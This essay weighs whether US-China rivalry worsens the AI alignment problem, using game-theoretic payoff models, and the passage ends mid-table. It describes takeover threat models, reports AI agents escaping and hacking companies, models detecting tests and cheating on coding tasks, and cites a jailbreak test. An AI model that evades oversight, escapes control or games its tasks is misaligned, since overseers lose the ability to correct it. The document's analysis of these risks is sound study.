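# Does international rivalry add much to the AI alignment problem?

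## What is the disagreement about?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but companies in the United States and China keep producing more capable systems, and some of these companies say they aim to build it. One worry is that the builders may not know how to make such a system pursue the goals they intend, which is the alignment problem. Another is that states may race each other to build it. The disagreement is about how much such a race adds to the alignment problem.

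One view, which might be called alignment-first, is that international rivalry adds little to the alignment problem. If no one can align a superintelligence, it doesn't matter which country builds it, and if someone can, the hard part is over and agreement between countries is comparatively easy. The rivalry view is that competition between states is a separate difficulty that makes alignment harder to achieve and would remain after someone achieved it.

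Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment nonprofit, put the alignment-first view most plainly in a podcast conversation that MIRI posted as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He said the "big big problem" is that nobody knows how to make a well-behaved AI, however good their intentions. If every AI in the contest is unfriendly, "there's no point in even talking about the arms race". He called the race only the "little big problem", and gave the example of a world in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wants to build a nice AI and China is being responsible, but Russia copies China's code and removes the safeguards.

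Yudkowsky supplies only half of the view, though, since he did not describe agreement as easy. He immediately added that the little big problem is still a very large one, and later in the conversation he described developers who each drop a bit more safety work to keep up with the others. He thought that even a developer that got alignment right would have to use its system to shut down everyone else's efforts, because an AI simple enough for its makers to understand would be too weak to fend off an unrestrained superintelligence.

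The claim that agreement would be easy is easier to find in comment threads than in papers. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, asked readers of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* to talk him out of his fear that having several obedient superhuman systems would lead to conflict. One reader replied that every major participant would by then have superhuman advice. If a winner-take-all contest were heading for disaster and cooperation were possible, the reader argued, the advisers would see this and say so. Herd was not persuaded, because none of the suggestions he received looked workable to him.

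*Alignment is not all you need*, an essay by a staff member at the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact, is one of the most direct published statements of the rivalry view. It supposes that someone has solved alignment perfectly, which still leaves pressure to deploy before competitors do and the prospect that whoever comes first gains lasting military, economic and political dominance. The essay says such challenges "exist independently of the alignment problem". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a longer, scholarly case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They identify three dangers in a race: a state's rival may win, the contest may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Only loss of control depends on alignment failing, and they think racing makes that failure more likely too, because advanced AI is faster and easier to build without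 regard for safety.

Some people hold parts of both views. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time and that nobody will have that time on the current course. That fits the alignment-first view. But his remedy, in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), is a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down, which makes relations between the two countries part of the alignment problem.

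### The terms

Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, whatever those goals are. In *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), an episode of Harris's podcast Making Sense, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that talks people into suicide. If its programmers wanted that, the result may be a failure of niceness, but it is a "success of alignment". Solving alignment means being able to make a superintelligence reliably pursue its makers' intended goals, which is much harder than doing so with a chatbot.

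Rendall and colleagues explain how makers can fail even at this. They may specify the wrong objective, so that the system does what they asked for but not what they wanted. They may train it by reinforcement, using rewards as a stand-in for what people want, and find that a capable system collects them in ways nobody intended. Rewards also shape a system's behaviour without revealing its goals. A wide range of goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Today's leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes a wrong goal harder to catch.

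Loss of control means that an unaligned system acts against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct it. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to take things people need and to keep them from switching it off, even if it weren't hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption.

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up its AI development because of what it fears or hopes will follow from one side being first. People disagree about whether the United States and China are in one. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", but they titled their own article *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Rendall and colleagues see plenty of racing talk in Washington but no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

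### Two kinds of agreement

"Coordination" covers two tasks, though people on both sides speak of it as one. While alignment is unsolved, states would need to agree not to build superintelligence, or to delay it. Once someone has solved alignment, states would need an agreement to share aligned superintelligence, which would settle who may hold it, how they may use it and who benefits.

A government that believes something might kill everyone gives up little by refraining from it, provided it can check that others are refraining too. Sharing, however, means giving up part of something immensely valuable, and the state that would have to share is the one that needs the others least.

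*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a detailed agreement to hold off on building superintelligence. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and rely heavily on states verifying each other's compliance, mainly by tracking AI chips and how they are used. Its authors think the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they expect advances in AI to weaken it and see no political will for it yet. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, wonders whether holding off is as hard as people assume, since several of the people supposedly carried along by the race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

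Herd's essay sketches how an agreement to share might work. The first people to have a superhuman AI would declare a global moratorium on building more, enforce it with that AI, and spread the benefits widely enough to bring other governments on board. Herd hopes for this outcome but does not predict it.

This distinction weakens the alignment-first view. The claim that agreement becomes easy once someone has solved alignment applies only to sharing. States would have to agree to refrain earlier, before anyone has a solution and while they still disagree about how bad the danger is. Even if sharing would be easy, it doesn't follow that the world will get that far.

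### Four outcomes

Suppose that one of two rival states builds superintelligence first. Either it is aligned or it isn't, which gives four cases.

| | Our side builds it first | Their side builds it first |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The system pursues our goals. We decide whether to share. | The system pursues their goals. They decide whether to share. |
| **Unaligned** | Loss of control, for us and for them. | Loss of control, for them and for us. |

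The alignment-first view begins with the bottom row, where the two cells are the same. Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that if neither terrorists nor well-meaning university researchers can align an AI, "the outcome is exactly the same" whichever of them builds it. The cells in the top row differ, but on this view the two states can bargain over the difference.

The rivalry view begins with the gap between the cells in the top row. This gap is the winner's advantage, or how much better off the first state to build aligned superintelligence is than its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this advantage is very large. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that authoritarians could use it for world conquest. A state that believes this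 will hurry, and if hurrying makes its work careless, a larger gap in the top row makes the bottom row more likely. The rivalry view can therefore hold even if the bottom cells are identical, as long as the odds of landing in them depend on how the two states behave beforehand.

People who agree on every technical question can still disagree about how bad the top right cell is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) works through an example in which the United States considers Chinese military dominance exactly as bad as loss of control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an argument for a similar view in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. If a small error in an AI's values ruins the future once a superintelligence pursues them to the limit, the small differences between one person's values and another's might do so too. He doesn't accept the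 conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would do far better with such power than an unaligned machine would. On his estimate, the top right cell is worse for us than the top left but much better than the bottom row, which leaves much more room for a bargain.

The table leaves out the case in which nobody builds superintelligence, which is the goal of an agreement to refrain, and the case in which states go to war before anyone builds it. Both bear on whether a state should race at all. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) sums up the usual case for racing as "if we don't build it, they will". That argument treats the contest as a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman reply that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it can count on the other's.

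### What "solved" can mean

The alignment-first view depends on the word "solved", which can mean several things. A laboratory that announces a solution might mean only that a method exists, or it might mean that the method is cheap enough for everyone to use or that rivals can confirm the laboratory used it.

*Alignment is not all you need* raises the concern that even if an alignment method existed, developers in a hurry would fail to apply it properly. A reader replied that a developer who skips a working method dies just as surely as one who never had it, so anyone who has found a solution will use it. That is a good answer if skipping the method is plainly fatal. But in Yudkowsky's example, each racer thinks that doing a little less safety work lowers the odds of success only a little, and then the next racer makes the same cut.

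That temptation grows with the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money or lost performance involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If there is no tax, nobody gains by skipping alignment. The tax could even be negative. *Want to win the AGI race?* suggests that deployment may turn out to be limited by the ability to align the system, in which case the safest developer would also deploy first. If the tax is heavy, developers could leave an alignment method unused even though it exists.

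Even if a cheap method lets each state align its own system, each still has reason to fear the other's system if neither can show that its own is aligned. Showing it once might not be enough. Another of Herd's readers points out that alignment in today's openly downloadable models isn't "sticky", because people can remove it without losing much capability. An inspection would then be weak evidence that a system was still aligned a month later. The alignment-first view expects states to agree easily, but this seems to require a method that is both cheap and verifiable, and researchers could find a method that works years before they find one that meets those two conditions.

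Calling alignment "solved" also leaves open whom the system serves. In the 2025 episode, Yudkowsky distinguished a superintelligence that follows its operators' orders from one that runs things on benevolent principles with no particular humans in charge. His 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the second kind. The AI would do roughly what existing people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. One reason he gave was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. If every builder were sure to make that kind of system, the top two cells of the table would be nearly the same, and rivals would have little left to compete over.

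The first builders will probably not aim their AI at coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves that goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Herd expects the first systems to take orders, partly because obedience looks easier to achieve and partly because people in charge of such projects like power. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests. So the kind of aligned AI that rivals could most plausibly agree on easily is the least likely to come first.

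People can easily switch between the two meanings without noticing. In the comments on *Alignment is not all you need*, the reader who argued that builders would always use a working alignment method also argued that an aligned AI would look after everybody's economic welfare. The essay's author replied that an AI aligned to its creators might work fine for them and not be great for the world. The reader agreed, and admitted to having used a different meaning of "alignment" in each argument.

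People at the alignment-first end tend to find all this premature. Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, said in the same Making Sense episode that nobody yet gets to "bicker about where exactly to point the super intelligence", since nobody can point it anywhere reliably. Carlsmith reports a sharper version of this objection, that asking "aligned with whom?" is like fighting over a poisoned banana. He grants that the question is divisive, that it may spur racing, and that it won't matter if everyone ends up dead, but he still thinks it is worth asking. The question is hard to avoid when considering rivalry, because governments that expect an answer they dislike may act on that expectation long before anyone solves alignment.

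How much rivalry adds depends on three possible effects. Racing may use up the time and care needed to solve alignment. Solving alignment may in turn intensify the race, because a state that trusts its own AI has less to fear from building it and more to gain from building it first. Rivalry could also cause harm through war or domination, even if every AI system obeyed its makers.

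## If no one can align a superintelligence, does it matter who builds it first?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, distinguishes an arms race, which at least leaves the winner ahead, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line" (Tegmark, 2024, *The Hopium Wars*). He was arguing against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly, keeps chips from its adversaries, and then offers them a share of the benefits if they stop competing. Tegmark thinks the coalition would lose control of its AI before it had any benefits to offer.

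His argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make, has five premises:

1. An unaligned superintelligence would escape its builder's control.
2. The builder's values would not pass into it.
3. The harm would fall on everyone.
4. That harm would be at least as bad as losing to a rival.
5. Nobody in the race will solve alignment in time.

If all five are true, the state that wins the race is no better off than the state that loses it, and each would have done at least as well if its rival had won with an aligned system.

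### Control and values

Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp" in *Aligned to whom?*, an answer to a common objection on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would take control of the planet from everyone, including its creators. They consider it dangerous even to believe that the first builder gets to decide what to do with the system, because leaders who believe this will hurry to be first.

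Soares expects whoever builds a superintelligence to lose control of it, and he explained why to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025). Engineers can test alignment ideas on weak systems and learn from the failures, because a weak system that tries to escape doesn't get far. Once a system is capable enough, a failed idea means it escapes, copies itself and takes control of the resources people would need to stop it. Soares thinks humanity could solve the problem with a few retries but won't get them.

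In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. Better security could stop a system from stealing a copy of itself, cheap models could monitor its memory and messages for signs of malice, and billions of other capable AI agents might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those other agents on humanity's side either. Soares also doubts that developers will take the precautions. People used to assure him that nobody would let a powerful AI onto the internet, and then developers connected their systems as soon as they could.

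Events in 2026 support him on that. *One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI got loose in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents were far from superintelligent and didn't gain lasting control of anything. The episode is therefore good evidence that developers secure their systems badly, but weaker evidence that no safeguard could work.

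Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* that an AI doesn't automatically take on the preferences of whoever builds it. Developers train modern AI systems with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't tell from those numbers what its goals are. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, a kind laboratory and a cruel one could each build an AI with goals the laboratory didn't choose.

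Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, test the result and change course. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, adds that training carries over to new situations to some degree. Models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, have also followed instructions in programming and in other languages. If some of the training survives even when alignment fails, the builder's choices would still affect the system that escapes. The two bottom cells of the table in the previous section would then differ somewhat, though nobody knows by how much, and it would matter a little who had built the system.

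### Would the harm fall on everyone?

Soares expects an unaligned superintelligence to cause harm out of indifference, so it would have no reason to spare the country that built it. Bateman contrasted this with climate change, where Russia might gain a little from thawed ports. Soares thinks all countries share an interest in "not racing to be the first to lose control".

It's less clear that everyone would die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, on average about half of the people alive would die, with roughly a 25% chance of extinction. It argues that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such an AI could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival could be enough. One reader put the chance of an AI caring even that much at no more than 10–15%.

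This objection weakens the argument less than it might seem to. The survivors in Redwood Research's scenario still lose all power over their future. More importantly, the third premise concerns how the harm is distributed, and a takeover that killed half of humanity would still give neither state a reason to prefer its own unaligned system to its rival's. The argument would be much weaker if the builder's own citizens were more likely to survive. An AI might spare some people because it temporarily needed human allies, but there is no obvious reason those allies would be from the builder's country.

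### Is it as bad as losing to a rival?

A government might accept that an unaligned system would ruin both sides and still think losing the race would be just as bad. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that people who talk about winning an AI race rarely ask what calling it a race implies. Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country now has electric power. Cars and computers spread similarly. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't.

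Alexander thinks AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it improved itself past some threshold so fast that a country six months behind went from nearly level to hopelessly outclassed overnight. In that case, the makers would have no chance to check and correct the system along the way, so it would be the hardest kind to align. He complains that some people contradict themselves by dismissing alignment on the grounds that AI is just another technology, then refusing any delay on the grounds that America must win.

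Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a case that Alexander's choice leaves out. The company says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, yet it still considers it essential for democracies to stay ahead. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A lead can evidently be very valuable even without an overnight leap in capabilities. But this advantage is temporary and comes from a system that people still control, and falling behind in this way would be far less bad than losing control of AI for good.

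Lasting authoritarian rule might be that bad. Anthropic notes that repression has always needed human enforcers, who limit how far it can go, and that powerful AI could remove the need for them. A reader commenting on *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the real disagreement is over this risk. The reader guessed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of the entente strategy, puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5–25% but the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervenes. Tegmark answered that even someone with those beliefs would be crazy to build AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thought both countries should build the most powerful AI they could control and keep deterring each other as they do now. His answer is a good one if the rival also stops short of AGI,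 but it is less useful to a government that is sure the rival won't.

Such rule may not be permanent. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, points out that any system for predicting who is a threat needs a cut-off. If the rulers set it low, they punish harmless people and provoke a backlash, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Today's surveillance systems have this problem, but a superintelligence might make so few mistakes that the cut-off would hardly matter.

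Alexander's essay on races goes further and questions whether it would matter much who ruled. He reasons that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody can revolt against someone who controls a superintelligence. There would also be so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let people enjoy it. He admits that his argument depends heavily on the ruler not being a sadist. In a later essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he sounds more worried, and says that people who appreciate what superintelligence could do are reluctant to let it "fall into the hands of dictators".

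Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) even leans towards the view in its title. It argues that anyone who would seize the world is likely to be ruthless and may be vengeful, while developers work hard to reward AI systems for being kind and honest. The self-described rough research note concedes that an AI takeover would suggest much of this training had failed. If the note is right, the fourth premise is false, but that wouldn't be much comfort to a state in a race, because a small group in the winning country could seize power too.

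### Will anyone solve alignment in time?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a worse position than the operators of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual they neglected. AI developers have no such manual, and Yudkowsky and Soares give them "almost no chance of success". Tegmark is similarly pessimistic because he thinks AGI is closer than any method of controlling it. He challenged those who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a secret plan ought to share it, because if it loses the race, it will be glad that the winner can control its AI.

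The most common reply is that AI could help with alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which developers have an AI they can trust with research tasks that take a human expert a year. They ask it to build a successor they can trust with two-year tasks, then repeat the process with each successor. No step requires aligning a system vastly smarter than the one doing the aligning. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones.

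A commenter on the essay illustrated that worry with Anthropic's Claude, which still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where a computer can often catch the cheating. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a change to an AI has made it more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight.

The essay concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. The same commenter thought this mistook ignorance for balanced evidence. Someone asked for the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139, might give each digit the same odds, but it has to be 0 because 10 is one of the numbers multiplied. The example helps the book's case only if there is an equally decisive argument about alignment, which is what the two sides disagree about.

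Experts' estimates are about as far apart. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and putting the risk above 50% on another. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). These figures allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the period, and some leave out takeovers that people survive, so the chance of losing control if somebody does build it could be higher.

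### What is at stake in who wins

Let p be the probability of loss of control if someone builds superintelligence, and suppose for now that it's the same for both states. Let W be how good it is for us to build an aligned system first, L how good it is for us if the rival does, and D how good it is for us if someone loses control. Then, on average,

- if we build first, we get (1 − p)W + pD
- if they build first, we get (1 − p)L + pD

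Subtracting one from the other removes pD, which leaves

(1 − p)(W − L).

The stake in who wins is the winner's advantage, W − L, multiplied by the chance that the winner's system is aligned. This result doesn't depend on how bad loss of control would be, which is another reason why it matters little here whether an unaligned system would kill everyone or half of humanity.

Suppose that W is 100, L is 60 and D is 0, so that the winner's advantage is 40. Being first is then worth 36 points to us at p = 0.1, 20 at p = 0.5 and 2 at p = 0.95. A state that was going to build first anyway would gain 10 points by removing the whole risk of loss of control at p = 0.1, and 95 at p = 0.95. Being first is therefore worth more than removing the risk when alignment is likely to succeed, but very little when alignment is likely to fail. It is worth nothing only if p is 1, and at Yudkowsky's 99.5% it would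 be worth 0.2 points.

### A careful builder and a careless one

The calculation changes if one state is better at alignment than the other. Alexander's essay on races grants that if some developers knew how to align AI, it would be good for them to get there before developers who didn't care, although he would prefer everyone to cooperate. If our probability of losing control is p₁ and the rival's is p₂, the stake becomes

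(1 − p₁)(W − L) + (p₂ − p₁)(L − D).

The new term is the extra risk from the rival's carelessness, multiplied by how much better the rival's aligned victory would be for us than loss of control. With the same values as before:

| Our chance of losing control | Rival's chance | Value to us if we build first | Value to us if they do | Stake in who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 | 54 | 36 |
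| 0.1 | 0.3 | 90 | 42 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

A careless rival gives us a reason to care who is first, and a fairly strong one in the middle of the range. The reason is weak if our own risk is 0.95, because the rival can hardly do worse. If being careful could lower our risk to 0.75 while the rival's stayed at 0.95, the stake would rise from 2 to 22. The strength of the reason therefore depends on how much being careful can achieve when nobody has a method that works. Yudkowsky and Soares think it can achieve almost nothing, even for developers with the best intentions.

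Anthropic thinks American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went along with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. The test measures whether a model helps people do harm, though, and a laboratory could be excellent at preventing that and still have no idea how to control a system smarter than its staff. OpenAI's runaway agents and Hubinger's remark both suggest that American developers haven't got much further on that problem.

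China's leaders may also care about the risk of losing control. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The warning is a reason not to assume that the rival will always be the careless one. By the formula, if our own chance of losing control were 0.5 and the rival's were below about 0.17, we'd be better off letting the rival win.

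A careful builder might also worry about falling behind. Alexander's 2025 essay estimates that the safety rules then under discussion in America would add only 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power over China to about 9.8-fold. The estimate seems right for those rules, which mostly require companies to run tests and disclose the results, but the care needed to align a superintelligence could add far more to the cost.

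If we treat the rival's victory as being as bad as loss of control, L equals D in the formula and the winner's advantage rises to 100. Being first is then worth 90 points at p = 0.1, 50 at p = 0.5 and 5 at p = 0.95. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that Washington and Beijing are already in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other side will get it first. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the rival's carelessness doesn't matter to us, since we lose just as much either way. Anyone who thinks the rival's rule would be worse than loss of control would prefer the rival to be careless.

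Who builds first therefore matters little if p is close to 1 for every builder who might be first, or if the winner's advantage is small. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on p being close to 1. Alexander's essay on races relies on the winner's advantage being small, so it would support much the same conclusion even if alignment turned out to be easy. Someone who puts p at 10% or 50% and fears being ruled by the rival can agree that an unaligned system would ruin both sides and still care a great deal who wins. Caring who wins isn't enough to justify racing, because all these comparisons assume that somebody builds a superintelligence, and a state may do better if nobody does.

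## When is it in a state's own interest not to race?

Critics say an agreement not to race can't last, because each state would gain by breaking it. Whether they are right depends on which of two games the states are playing.

### The two games

*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates both games with nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them costs a country 1 point, and that a country with nuclear weapons can take 2 points from a rival without them. If both countries build, neither can take anything. Our payoffs are then:

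| | They don't build | They build |
|---|---|---|
| **We don't build** | 0 | −2 |
| **We build** | 1 | −1 |

Each country does better by building, whether or not the other does. Both therefore build and end up with −1, though both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises not to build don't help, since each country gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

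Once both countries have the weapons, the decision to use them is a different game. Suppose each country could retaliate after an attack, but striking first would weaken the other's retaliation a little:

| | They don't strike | They strike |
|---|---|---|
| **We don't strike** | 0 | −5 |
| **We strike** | −2 | −4 |

In a trust dilemma, each country does best to hold its fire if the other does, but does slightly better by striking if the other is going to strike. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country can gain by attacking alone, but mutual attack is stable too. Each country's main problem is working out what the other will do.

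### How likely does loss of control have to be?

The post then asks which game the AI race resembles. Let W now be how much a state gains by building aligned superintelligence first, and D how much it loses if anyone loses control, both compared with a world in which nobody builds it. As before, p is the chance that the builder loses control. If neither state builds, each gets 0. A state that builds alone gets, on average,

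(1 − p)W − pD.

Mutual restraint is stable if this is less than 0, because then neither state wants to be the one that breaks it. Rearranging gives

p > W/(W + D).

If losing control of AI is as bad as winning the race is good, a state is better off not racing only when the chance of losing control is above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

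To fill in the rest of the game, the post assumes that the first superintelligence settles the matter, that each side is equally likely to win if both build, and that the loser loses as much as the winner gains. With W at 100 and D at 900, our payoffs are:

| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| We build alone | 50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| They build alone | −140 | −260 |

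At a 5% risk, we would gain by building while they held back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, we would do better to hold back as long as they did, which makes it a trust dilemma. We would still build if they did, because their system would endanger us anyway and building would give us a chance of winning.

The formula for the threshold compares building alone with nobody building. The rival doesn't win in either case, so the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing to the rival would be. A government can therefore be terrified of the rival winning and still have no reason to break an agreement the rival is keeping.

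How large D is compared with W depends partly on how good the present is. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that winning with an aligned system is worth 100 and loss of control is worth 0. If a world without superintelligence is worth 90, winning adds only 10 and loss of control takes away 90, so the threshold is 10%. If the present is worth only 50, the threshold is 50%. One reader of the post argued that the gain from winning might be larger than the loss from losing control, because the winner could use the resources of much of the universe. The reader doubted that politicians think that way, but added that an ageing leader could have a personal motive, because getting superintelligence soon might let them live almost indefinitely. The post's author thought that heads of laboratories might take this into account but that government officials mostly don't.

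Changing the other assumptions can produce different games. If the loser suffers much less than the winner gains, both states may prefer a race to mutual restraint when p is very low, so neither would want an agreement. With a loss of 20 instead of 100, this happens when p is below about 4%. A second superintelligence might also be dangerous even if the first was aligned. If any unaligned system would be fatal, whether first or second, and the two states' chances of failure were independent, a state would do better to hold back once p exceeded W/D, or about 11% in the example, even if its rival raced.

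Katja Grace points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people can race even when going fast isn't clearly good for them. So the fact that developers are racing isn't evidence that they are right to.

### How much trust does restraint need?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma from what advocates of racing believe, which is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival. These assumptions make winning seem essential, but they also imply that building superintelligence is dangerous. A system able to defeat any military would be the worst possible system to lose control of, and, as Alexander argued, a system that improved fast enough to leave rivals hopelessly behind would be the hardest kind to align.

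This is a good argument that D is large if W is, but it doesn't show how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. Their conclusion relies more on the assumption that states want security rather than conquest. A state that already feels secure gains little by winning, so W is small and even a modest risk would deter it. Deterring a state that wants to dominate the world, or that already feels unsafe, would take a much larger risk.

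In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state gets 10 points if both states hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if only it races and 0 if only its rival races. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back gives the state 10q points on average, and racing gives 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

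Those payoffs are only illustrative, though, and they make restraint look very attractive. In the post's model, with W at 100 and D at 900, the confidence a state needs before it holds back varies a great deal:

| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed if the rival's victory costs us 100 | If it costs us 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 93% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Fear of the rival's victory doesn't affect the threshold, so it can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But it makes wrongly trusting the rival a worse mistake in the government's eyes, so a frightened government needs better evidence that the rival will hold back before it does the same.

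The other example, in which the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, requires far more than 11% confidence. The United States is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence, but sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States builds. For an agreement to change this, the United States would have to believe that the chance of China building was below 10%.

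Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes a model of rival AI companies in which trust plays a similar role. Trust here means how likely each company thinks the other is to be rational. If trust is low, the companies always race until disaster strikes. If it is intermediate, they might either stop at once or race until disaster, and both outcomes are stable. If it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

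### What if one state is ahead?

So far, the two states have been equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard who each choose to race or pause. They use five quantities:

- Δ is how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
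- C is the cost of loss of control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, it determines how far luck can overcome a lead.
- s is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk.

A state's average payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

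where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that has paused has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's lead.

In this model, someone still eventually builds superintelligence and wins after a pause, but with no risk. That makes pausing look better than it may be, since a real pause could end with alignment still unsolved.

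Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. Let P be the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. The state will pause if its rival pauses once

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races once

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Take two equal rivals, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Then P is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The first threshold comes to about 1.6 and the second to about 8.9. Each state will therefore join a pause once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but it won't pause alone until loss of control is about 8.9 times as bad. In between, the outcome depends on trust. The payoffs on each side of the thresholds look like this:

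| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | We race alone | We pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
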